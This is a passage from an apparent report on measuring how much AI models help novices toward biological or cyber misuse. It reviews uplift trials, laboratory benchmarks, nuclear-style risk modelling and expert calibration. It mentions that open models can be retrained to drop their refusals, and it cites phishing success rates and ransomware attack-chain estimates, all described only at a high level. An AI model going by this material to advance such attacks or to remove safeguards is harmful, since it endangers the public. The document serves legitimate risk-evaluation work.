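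Refusals might explain some of the gap. Reflection AI does not report how often Beam refused during the trial, but Beam correctly refused BioTIER's high-risk requests 64.6 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35.9 per cent for Kimi K3. The two models have similar knowledge, with Beam scoring 52.0 per cent and Kimi K3 50.5 per cent on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test. But refusals cannot explain the whole gap, since most Kimi users also scored zero, and Kimi K3 was well ahead on the order-screening task, where Beam never refused. If refusals did hold Beam's users back, that is limited reassurance, because people can download the model and retrain it to comply.

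Reflection AI concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial had no internet group, so it could not measure uplift in the usual sense. The scores still limit how much a model could have helped, because it cannot have added more points than its users scored, and the average scores were very low. But that limit applies only to these 20 people on this task. One of the ten Beam users scored above zero, so the true share of novices who would make some progress with Beam could be as high as 45 per cent. For Kimi K3, it could be as high as 56 per cent. No virologists took the same test, so it is also unclear whether anyone could have done well in five hours.

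Even a precise comparison with another model would not show how much both models add to what people could do before AI. If each of five successive releases made novices 1.2 times as successful as the one before, every developer could report a small marginal effect, yet the fifth model would make novices about 2.5 times as successful as they were originally. Anthropic avoids this problem by judging its models against the tools available in 2023, when it first published its safety policy. That fixed baseline suits measuring total risk, but it will become harder to reproduce in an experiment as older search tools disappear. A developer deciding whether one more open release matters can reasonably use Reflection AI's comparison, provided that someone also tracks total risk.

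### Threats to validity

*Principles and Guidelines* groups the weaknesses of uplift trials under five principles. Four are long-standing kinds of validity: whether the outcome measures the right thing, whether the model caused the difference, whether the result holds elsewhere, and whether the statistics support the claim. The fifth is transparency. The guidelines also list problems specific to AI, such as control participants who secretly use a model and developers who update a model partway through a study.

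Small samples are the most obvious weakness. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends enough participants to give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern, such as a fivefold increase, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 2 to 10 per cent would then take about 220 people in each group. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a stricter significance level of 0.5 per cent for new causal claims, which would require about 340. Trials that use graded scores can use fewer participants, but groups of ten are too small for most purposes. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, urges Anthropic to expand its evaluations with human participants.

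The stricter level is sensible for a claim that AI improves productivity, but in a safety trial it makes a dangerous effect easier to dismiss, because a developer can describe a large but uncertain uplift as unproven. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* has a better rule for safety trials. It treats a missed danger as worse than a false alarm and requires a developer that reports no meaningful uplift to show that the whole plausible range of the effect lies below a limit set in advance. None of the planning trials described here has shown this convincingly.

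Graders also introduce errors. Anthropic considered a related set of 33 questions on biological weapons unreliable because people had to mark the answers. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, answers from people with AI averaged 92 words, compared with 41 from the control group. Most of those tests had fixed correct answers, so length alone could not raise a score. But an expert marking a written plan might be more easily impressed by fluent detail or guess which group wrote it.

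Paid volunteers may also try less hard than an attacker would. Most participants in Zhang and colleagues' written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. The researchers point out that this gave them little reason to cheat, but it also weakened their incentive to persist. Attackers are self-selected for persistence, and the most capable of them matter more than the average. From that point of view, the Kimi user who scored 56 is the most interesting participant in Reflection AI's trial and should not be discounted as an outlier. Only a much larger trial could show whether one novice in ten or one in a thousand would do as well.

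Trials last hours or days, while a real attempt could take months. The little evidence available suggests that extra time would widen the gap between people with AI and people with only the internet, rather than let the internet users catch up. Zhang and colleagues collected answers at regular intervals and found that scores improved over time on most tests for people with AI, while the control group's scores hardly changed.

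Whether refusals distort a trial depends on its purpose. Zhang and colleagues left safeguards on and found that 89.6 per cent of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. AI models produced that figure by reading the participants' notes, so it counts people who did not mention a problem. The same analysis recorded "LLM refusal" for 22.1 per cent of participants in the control condition, who had no model to refuse them, which suggests the coding was unreliable.

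Models also change faster than researchers can run trials. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through data collection for the study by Zhang and colleagues, and only 11 per cent of participants used it. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.5. Even in a developer's own trials, participants may use an early version. In Anthropic's trial of Sonnet 4 with novices, they used a version that was probably less capable than the one released. *Principles and Guidelines* therefore recommends that researchers fix and report the exact model version, and treat a single study as evidence about one configuration.

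Delay matters much more for a finding of no uplift than for a finding of uplift, because the next model may have the ability that the last one lacked. If an older model helped novices, a more capable successor with the same safeguards probably will too.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to past trials, and running new trials only as spot checks or when the prediction exceeds a set threshold. Fitting the formula would require many trials with the same task, rubric and kind of participant. The Opus 4.5 system card gives three ratios from comparable expert trials, and the time limit changed between the last two.

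## The 2025 laboratory trial and what it says about benchmarks

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research non-profit in Massachusetts, ran an uplift trial in which novices did real laboratory work with a harmless virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe it as the largest and longest trial of its kind. The participants used models that already outscored most virologists on written questions, so the trial is also the best available check on whether such scores predict what people can do in a laboratory with a model's help.

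### Eight weeks of laboratory work

The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had no more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. Most had some background in science. About four in five were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers.

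Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. For each task they received a goal but no protocol, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The five tasks were measuring tiny volumes of liquid (pipetting), keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA into a specified sequence (molecular cloning), producing the harmless virus, and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The middle three model the core steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the researchers registered success at all three as the primary outcome before the trial began.

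### Few people finished, with or without AI

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
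| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.79 (0.24 to 2.62)** |

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. A one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit from AI, gave a P-value of 0.759. If AI made no difference, a result at least this good for the AI group would occur about three times in four.

The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture (P = 0.059), where people with AI succeeded about six days earlier on average and typically needed three attempts instead of four. Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, 79.7 per cent of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5 per cent of those without (P = 0.025). This evidence is suggestive but not firm, because the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, and a two-sided test would roughly double both P-values.

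Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues decided after the trial to fit a statistical model to all five tasks together. For a hypothetical further task of the same kind, the model predicts that AI would multiply the success rate by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For the core tasks it gives a ratio of 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79, because the estimate also draws on the tasks on which the AI group did better. The 1.42 figure is a reasonable summary of a weak positive trend, but it describes a task that nobody performed, and five tasks give little evidence of how much the effect varies between tasks.

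The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. This count overstates the evidence because the steps are cumulative, so a group in which more people start a task will tend to stay ahead at each later step. Separate models for each task, based only on the furthest step each person reached, gave a probability of between 81 and 96 per cent that AI helped people get further.

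### What 77 people per group could detect

With success rates of *p*₁ and *p*₂ in the two groups, the number of people needed in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, at the usual two-sided 5 per cent level, is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

For a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, this gives

7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.066² ≈ 320.

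With about 77 people per group, the trial had a little under a 30 per cent chance of detecting a doubling. Hong and colleagues, using their one-sided test, calculate a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and 73 per cent for a tripling. Reliably detecting even the gain observed in cell culture would take about 200 people per group.

The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than anyone had expected. Its planners had assumed that 18.8 per cent of people without AI and 40.4 per cent of those with it would complete the core tasks, in which case 75 people per group would have been enough. Subject experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12 and 27 per cent.

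The trial refuted those predictions if they are expressed as differences in percentage points, but not if they are expressed as ratios. The 95 per cent interval for the difference in completion runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6.9 points in favour of the AI group. The forecasters had predicted a gain of 15 points and the planners almost 22, so both predictions fall outside the interval. As ratios, the predictions are 2.25 and 2.15, and the trial's interval for the ratio extends to 2.62, so the models may have more than doubled a novice's chance of finishing.

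*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* uses a fivefold increase as its example threshold, which is well outside the interval. For these models, tasks and participants, the trial therefore comes closer to a rule-out than any of the planning trials did, although nobody had set that threshold in advance.

Success was also concentrated in a few very capable people, which the average doesn't show. Of the nine internet users who produced the virus, five had also succeeded at cloning, compared with 14 of the 76 in the whole group. A trial with nine completions in total can't show how AI affects such people, whom an attacker is most likely to resemble.

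### Where the cloning task went wrong

Cloning was the only task on which the AI group did worse, though that group was ahead at every step except the last. The original data suggested that the practical work was the problem. Of the 60 people with AI who requested any materials, the researchers counted 56 as requesting the right ones, but only 12 went on to produce the correct DNA.

Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reexamined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that many of the 56 had requested several items, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. The reanalysis classified people by what they actually used in their last attempt.

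| People with AI, cloning task | Original coding | Recoding |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Counted as making a workable choice | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate after a workable choice | 21% | 41% |

Under the original coding, 44 of the 48 people who failed had chosen the correct materials. Under the new coding, only 17 had, and the other 31 ended up attempting something that could not have worked, however skillfully they did it. Choosing the materials is a purely computational step, so a language model ought to be useful for it, but in the transcripts the models often gave incorrect advice about it.

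This attributes a good part of the failures to the models rather than to novices' manual skill, though how much is uncertain. People who chose correctly may have been more careful in general, so the others might not have reached 41 per cent even with the right materials. That figure is based on only 29 people, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about 26 to 59 per cent. Some people might also have failed with the right materials and then switched to the wrong ones, in which case their last attempt would be misleading about the cause. Because these counts cover only people with AI, they do not show whether the models' advice was worse than what the internet group found for itself.

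Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written prompts much better. As a rough estimate of the possible effect, if all 60 people had made a workable choice and 41 per cent of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task, or 32 per cent, compared with 18 per cent of the internet group. The calculation favours the models because it assumes equal manual skill, but it turns a slight deficit into a substantial gain without assuming that anyone's manual skill improves.

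### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to write down, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. If making a weapon requires a lot of it, a novice would get stuck even with help from a model that had learned every textbook, and written tests would overstate the danger.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* starts from the view that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge in biology. It reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five used only the internet, and the other five used the internet and OpenAI's o1. One person in the internet group and three in the AI group finished on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were three in the internet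 group and four in the AI group. Chemical analysis confirmed the product for two of the three in the internet group and three of the four in the AI group.

Groups of five are far too small to distinguish those results, and staff helped anyone who got stuck. The pilot also gives little support for a skill barrier, since most of the people without AI finished, and its designers concluded that the task was too easy to reveal uplift. The designers' observations are more useful than their counts. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice gave volunteers repeated instructions to press a red button that their equipment didn't have.

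Active Site's own results are better evidence that the barrier is real. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and no need to conceal their work, but about 94 per cent did not complete the core tasks. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to watch someone perform the techniques. Even after the recoding, most people who made a workable choice in the cloning task failed to carry it out.

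SecureBio's scientists disagree. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that manual techniques such as pipetting take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, that learning to run a protocol in the right order and recognize common failures takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that this last kind of expert judgement is a real barrier to novices but maintain that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills.

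The trial fits the easier end of that scale. The median time to success was three days for pipetting and 45 days for cell culture in the internet group, compared with two and 31 days in the AI group. Biologists usually learn cell culture from a mentor, but more than half of the novices in the internet group managed it without a mentor or a model. Hong and colleagues call this success rate much higher than anticipated, although their sample-size calculation had assumed 53 per cent.

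Jia and colleagues also cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter the genetic engineering competition iGEM each year. This is weaker evidence, because most of those people had teachers. Robots may matter more in the long run. In the robot experiments in *ABC-Bench*, the model usually corrected a faulty script on its first attempt after seeing the error message. Automation can therefore replace some manual skill, though those experiments covered only one step.

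The two sides disagree more about which skills a weapon would require than about how hard each skill is, and a harmless trial cannot settle that. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that the virus in the trial is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. Participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project. The trial was easier than a real attempt in these ways, but harder in that participants could work for only four hours a day and had to stop after eight weeks.

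The reanalysis weakens the claim that novices failed mainly because they lacked hands-on laboratory skill. It also counts against the opposite claim, at least for novices in 2025. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued from a set of examples that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Models of that period often gave Active Site's participants wrong guidance on much simpler work.

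### Why high scores did not carry over

METR (2026), an AI testing organization with a researcher among the trial's senior authors, notes that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in the trial had access to o3. Taken as a forecast, the score implied a clear gain in the laboratory, and most of the experts surveyed expected one.

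Uplift measured on a computer would have been a poor forecast too. Zhang and colleagues found an odds ratio of 4.16 with models of about the same generation. Applied to the internet group's 6.6 per cent, that ratio predicts that about 23 per cent of people with AI would complete the core tasks, but 5.2 per cent did, with an interval of roughly 2 to 13 per cent. The people and the tasks differed, so the gap does not show that either study was wrong, but nobody should use uplift measured on a computer to estimate uplift in the laboratory.

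Among the individual steps, the planners expected AI to help most with cloning, raising success from 58.5 to 85.5 per cent, and least with cell culture, raising it from 53 to 58 per cent. The results were the reverse. Participants could get sound step-by-step instructions for cell culture from the models, but for cloning they needed an accurate analysis of DNA sequences, which the models often got wrong. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones.

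Written benchmarks leave out manual skill, but that explains only part of the gap. A computer-based test could have caught the errors in the cloning task if it had used the kind of prompts novices write. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, and that an expert who gets a wrong answer can recognize it and ask a better question. Many of the novices also made limited use of the models, and 40 per cent never uploaded an image. More use might not have helped, since heavier users did not do significantly better at cell culture, although that estimate is imprecise. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

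Several benchmarks from 2026 try to cover the messier parts of laboratory work.

- OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks that use raw experimental data, because charts selected for publication may leave out the ambiguity of ordinary results.
- *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) asks models to adapt a published protocol and follow the consequences through its later steps, using 149 changes that scientists really made. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2 per cent, and the other models between 34.1 and 47.1 per cent.
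- Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave agents a laboratory's records up to a decision and asked what to do next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the marking criteria.

Agents in the LabBench study interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The same model could therefore be much more useful to an experienced biologist, who can supply such a hint, than to a novice, who usually cannot. However, a more realistic task does not validate a benchmark, and answers here are marked against what the laboratory decided at the time, so a sensible alternative may score badly.

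The Los Alamos researchers suggest starting with a few large laboratory trials, finding the exact points at which AI helps or misleads people, and turning those points into tests that evaluators can repeat on every new model. The comparison of 2025 and 2026 models by Rodriguez and colleagues comes close to this. Its limitation is that replaying old questions to a new model shows whether the new model's advice is better, but not how the conversation would have continued, because a participant's next question depends on the model's last answer.

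### How long the result holds

METR counts four frontier models released during the trial. Participants had access to two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, for only about the last two weeks. The results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session.

A simple model shows how quickly such a result can expire. Let *U* be the largest effect that the trial leaves possible, *L* the smallest effect that would matter, and *g* the factor by which uplift grows every six months. The trial then supports a rule-out for

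ln(*L*/*U*) / ln(*g*) half-years.

With *U* = 2.62 and *L* = 5, the rule-out lasts about 21 months, until the spring of 2027, if growth is 20 per cent every six months. If growth is 50 per cent, it lasts ten months and ended in the spring of 2026. If a doubling would already matter, the trial never supported a rule-out, because *U* was above 2 from the start. The growth rate *g* is unknown because one trial supplies only one data point, and growth may not be smooth. The success rate could rise abruptly if a model stopped making a single kind of error, such as the wrong choices in the cloning task.

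METR proposes running such trials regularly, ideally every six months, to check the benchmarks that developers use in between. The proposal covers only releases that a developer can partly reverse, for instance by tightening safeguards. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, which METR compares with about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Staff are scarcer than money, because the trial took four people more than a year. A repeat of the same size would have nearly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 15 percentage points, METR's example of a result that would change the assessment. Detecting a doubling would require a trial about four times as large.

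Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of comparable size with 2026 models. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described greater uplift as something future studies could find. A developer that cites the 2025 result in support of a current model assumes that *g* is close to 1, but the transcripts suggest it is higher.

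## Risk models and expert judgement: validating the parts when the whole cannot be tested

A laboratory trial measures one link in the chain from a test score to a catastrophe. Estimating the whole risk means combining that link with all the others, including those nobody has measured. Nuclear engineers faced the same task in the early 1970s, when the United States was building dozens of reactors and none of its full-scale commercial plants had melted down.

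### Estimating a meltdown that had not happened

Their method, probabilistic risk assessment, breaks an accident into smaller failures that happen often enough to count, such as a pump that does not start, and calculates how often those failures would coincide. According to the workshop report by Jackson and colleagues, the first large-scale application to a complex engineered system was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study used two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from an initial fault, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree traces a failure back to its causes and shows whether any one of them is enough or several must occur together.

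Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is a reactor-year). Emergency cooling then fails if the power fails, which has a chance of 0.001, or if both of two pumps fail, each with a chance of 0.01. If the pumps fail independently, the chance that cooling fails is about

0.001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0011,

and the accident happens about once in 900,000 reactor-years. Nobody could observe so rare an event, but engineers can observe pipes, power supplies and pumps.

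The calculation depends heavily on the pumps failing independently. If one pump failure in ten has a cause that also disables the other pump, such as the same maintenance error, cooling fails almost twice as often. In March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cables, and the fire disabled several safety systems at once.

The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the method but could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. The group concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979, and two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania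 partly melted down. American reactors had by then accumulated roughly 500 reactor-years of operation, and at the study's rate the chance of a meltdown in that time was 2.5 per cent. The accident was evidence that the estimate was too low, but one event was not enough to determine by how much.

### Accident precursors

Smaller incidents provided more data. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and they corrected the mistake in time. Much the same sequence destroyed the reactor at Three Mile Island 18 months later.

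Engineers call an event like the one at Davis-Besse an accident precursor, because it completes part of the path to an accident. For each precursor, analysts estimate the chance *q* that the remaining barriers would also have failed. They then add up these chances and divide by the *T* reactor-years in the record:

accident rate ≈ (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + …) / *T*.

Suppose a record of 400 reactor-years contains no meltdowns but 20 precursors, each of which had a 1 in 100 chance of becoming a meltdown. The absence of meltdowns alone gives only an upper bound of 3/400, or 0.0075 a year. The precursors give an estimate of 0.0005 a year.

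In 1982, analysts at Oak Ridge National Laboratory applied this method to American reactors from 1969 to 1979. They estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, at least 30 times the Reactor Safety Study's rate for meltdowns. The two estimates do not cover exactly the same kind of accident, a few events dominated the total, and the nuclear industry argued that the new estimate was much too high. Precursors are only a partial check, since analysts calculate each *q* from event trees much like those in the original model. But they show how often the early failures happen, and they can reveal paths to an accident that the model left out.

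An AI equivalent would need records of attackers who got partway. Few such records exist, and companies have reasons to keep them private. Workshop participants suggested copying NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a trusted third party that US aviation set up because companies hesitated to report incidents directly to their regulator.

### How AI risk models copy the method

SaferAI, a research non-profit, has built chains of this kind for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs who redirect company invoices to espionage by a leading state. Each model uses the earlier formula for expected harm, *H* = *N* × *p* × *s*, with *N* split into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes in a year. An attack succeeds only if every included step does, so the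 chance of success, *p*, is the product of the chances of success at each included step. The researchers took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 aims that attackers pursue during an operation. For each scenario, they first estimated the risk without useful AI and then asked how AI would change each factor.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader Bayesian network, a diagram of variables connected by arrows in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. SaferAI's chains are also Bayesian networks, but the proposed one would add defences and access to models, and would estimate the probability that AI has pushed cyber risk past a set threshold.

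Their example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get people to click on a link or reveal information. They cite an experiment in which 54 per cent of people clicked on links in messages from an automated AI system, the same share as for messages from human experts, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary phishing. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a new model can write messages that achieve the 54 per cent rate. The expected click rate is then 25 per cent. The model is then given a test that would be positive 80 per cent of the time if it had the ability and 20 per cent of the time if it did not. If the result is positive, the analyst's probability rises to 63 per cent and the expected click rate to 39 per cent. In a larger network, the change would also update every variable that depends on it.

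Modellers enter expert opinion into the network as if it were data. If they give an expert's estimate of 30 per cent the weight of 20 observations, it is equivalent to 6 successes in 20 cases. If investigators then record 8 successes in 10 real cases, the new estimate is (6 + 8)/(20 + 10), or 47 per cent. Where there are no real cases, as for a biological catastrophe, the expert's estimate stays unchanged.

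Standard versions of these networks cannot contain loops, so they cannot directly represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. The number of probabilities they need also grows quickly. For example, a variable with ten yes-or-no influences needs one for each of 1,024 combinations.

### From a benchmark score to a sum of money

BountyBench tests whether AI agents can find and exploit real software flaws. An OpenAI agent running the model o3 scored 12.5 per cent on it. SaferAI uses that score in its risk model of ransomware gangs of about ten people, who lock small companies' data and threaten to publish it unless the companies pay.

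The researchers first ranked the benchmark's tasks by difficulty, with help from AI judges, and used the score to identify the hardest task that such an agent could be expected to solve, which ranked 14th of 47. Simulated experts, which are language models prompted to answer as specialists, then read about this task and estimated how an AI able to solve it would change each step of the attack. One step is execution, getting the gang's code to run on the victim's computers. The most likely value for its chance of success was 50 per cent without AI and 61 per cent with it.

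By plain multiplication, the risk without AI is

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

Changing execution alone from 50 to 61 per cent raises this to about $125 million. Setting all five factors to their most likely values with AI raises it to about $190 million. The BountyBench score that informs the execution estimate also informs two other factors, the number of gangs and the number of attempts. If the benchmark is misleading about one of these three, it is probably misleading about the others too.

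SaferAI ran 100,000 simulations that drew each factor from the experts' range. With AI, 5 per cent of the results fell below $8.8 million a year and 5 per cent above $1.75 billion, about 200 times as much. The most likely result, $103 million, is not comparable to the $102 million without AI, because the first figure comes from simulation and the second from multiplying single values. Multiplying the most likely values of the steps with AI gives an 11 per cent chance that an attack succeeds, but the most likely result of the simulations was 1.6 per cent, since a low draw for any one step reduces the whole product.

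The effect of AI on a single step is also small compared with the uncertainty about it. For execution with AI, the simulated experts' range was 10 to 92 per cent. Their most likely value for a much stronger system that could solve even the hardest tasks was 60 per cent, slightly below their value for o3. Murray and colleagues acknowledge such reversals, call their results illustrative, and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

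### When the steps are correlated

Suppose an attack has four steps, attackers succeed at each step 20 per cent of the time on average, and there are ten attempts a year, each of which would cause $100 million of damage if it succeeded. These values are invented. If the steps are independent, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, and the expected harm is $1.6 million a year.

Now suppose that one attacker in five is skilled and succeeds at each step 80 per cent of the time, while the others succeed only 5 per cent of the time. The average for each step is still 20 per cent, but an attempt succeeds with probability

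0.2 × 0.8⁴ + 0.8 × 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.082.

The expected harm is now $82 million a year, about 50 times as much, although no average has changed.

| | Success rate if everyone tries the step | Success rate among attackers who get that far |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Step 2 | 20% | 65% |
| Step 3 | 20% | 79% |
| Step 4 | 20% | 80% |
| **All four steps** | **0.16%** | **8.2%** |

Multiplying the figures in the right-hand column gives the correct answer. SaferAI asks its experts for this kind of figure, the chance of each step given success at the one before. But an evaluator who tests people or models on each step separately gets the figures in the left-hand column. Entering those results directly into a risk model would make the danger look much smaller than it is.

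Errors in the estimates can also be correlated. Suppose each of four small probabilities could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction. If the errors are independent, some cancel, and the product could be wrong by a factor of about 9. If an expert is too optimistic or too pessimistic about every step, it could be wrong by a factor of 81. SaferAI partly allows for this by taking all the factors in each simulation from the same expert.

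The workshop report by Jackson and colleagues notes that most current models assume their parameters are independent, although AI abilities tend to rise together. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated. Estimating all 45 correlations could add more guesswork than it removes, which is a good reason to keep such models small.

### Checking a model from the inside

Participants in the workshop looked for checks that do not require a catastrophe. The simplest is sensitivity analysis, in which modellers vary one input and record how far the result moves. In the model of AI-assisted ransomware attacks, varying the number of gangs across its plausible range, from about 4 to 58, changes the risk by a factor of 16. Varying the chance that a gang finds its way around a victim's network, from 71 to 88 per cent, changes the risk by a factor of only 1.2. A mistake about the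 number of gangs therefore matters far more. Sensitivity analysis can show where better data would help, but it cannot reveal a step that the modellers left out.

A second check is whether the ranking of the factors is stable. Analysts can divide a change in risk among its causes using Shapley values, a game-theory method for sharing credit. When risk is a product, each factor's share depends on the logarithm of its own change. In the calculation that raised the ransomware risk from $102 million to $190 million, execution accounts for about 32 per cent of the change and the number of gangs for 28 per cent. If another panel of experts produced a very different ranking, the choice of which defences to strengthen would depend on which experts were asked. A stable ranking suggests that the model is coherent but not that it is accurate, because experts who share a mistake will also agree.

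Building several models with different structures can show whether a conclusion depends on one modeller's choices. Even if their estimates of total risk differ, they may all show that one safeguard would reduce risk more than another, which is often enough to make a decision. Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well. AI risk models have no comparable record, so any weights would mostly reflect the modellers' opinions. Agreement between models is also weak evidence if they all rely on the same benchmarks and the same few experts.

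Partial validation compares one estimate inside the model with the result of an experiment, such as an uplift trial. It is the only one of these checks that brings in new facts about the world, but it can be expensive. By the formula applied earlier to the laboratory trial, researchers would need about 310 people in each group to detect a rise from 50 to 61 per cent in the success rate of a single step. The volunteers would also have to resemble the members of a criminal gang. Small errors would still multiply. If four links are each correct to within a factor of 1.5, their product can be wrong by a factor of about 5.

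None of these methods shows how much of the total risk the model covers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out SaferAI's approach, accepts that scenarios must represent a large enough part of the possible risks before anyone can use them to decide on a release. Participants in the workshop suspected that many current models give only a lower bound, because they omit most scenarios. SaferAI's individual scenarios may overstate the risk, since they assume that attackers get past all safeguards and that defenders do not improve. Its totals are therefore not a reliable lower or upper bound.

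### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes an early pilot of SaferAI's approach. An expert who learns that a model can solve a certain hacking exercise might raise their estimate of the chance of success at one step of an attack by 5 per cent. Expert elicitation means collecting such judgements with structured methods.

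In SaferAI's larger study, nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached agreed to take part. For the ransomware scenario, each was asked for up to 50 estimates, one for each combination of factor and benchmark task. They gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range, then discussed their answers and revised them. One expert, apparently overlooking the baseline, gave a figure with AI that was a third of the figure without it. Another gave the same answer however hard the task was.

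The researchers gave all nine experts equal weight. They also checked whether those who disagreed most with the group gave wider ranges, as people aware of their own uncertainty should. The correlation between disagreement and range width varied from 0.08 to 0.8. This checks consistency, but the whole group could still be wrong.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that tests accuracy instead. Experts also answer questions whose answers the organizers know but the experts do not. For each question, they give a low value that they think the truth has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that they think it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. If an expert is well calibrated, 20 true answers should split roughly 1, 9, 9 and 1 across the four bands these values create. The table shows the splits for two invented experts.

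| | Below the range | Lower half | Upper half | Above the range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.00014 |

The calibration score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would deviate at least this much by luck. With *N* questions, *s* for the observed share in each band and *p* for the expected share, it comes from comparing

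2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Expert B is badly overconfident, because half of the true answers fell outside ranges that should have contained 90 per cent of them. Cooke multiplies calibration by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, so that nobody can win by being vague. Even if B's answers were three times as informative as A's, A would get about 2,000 times the weight.

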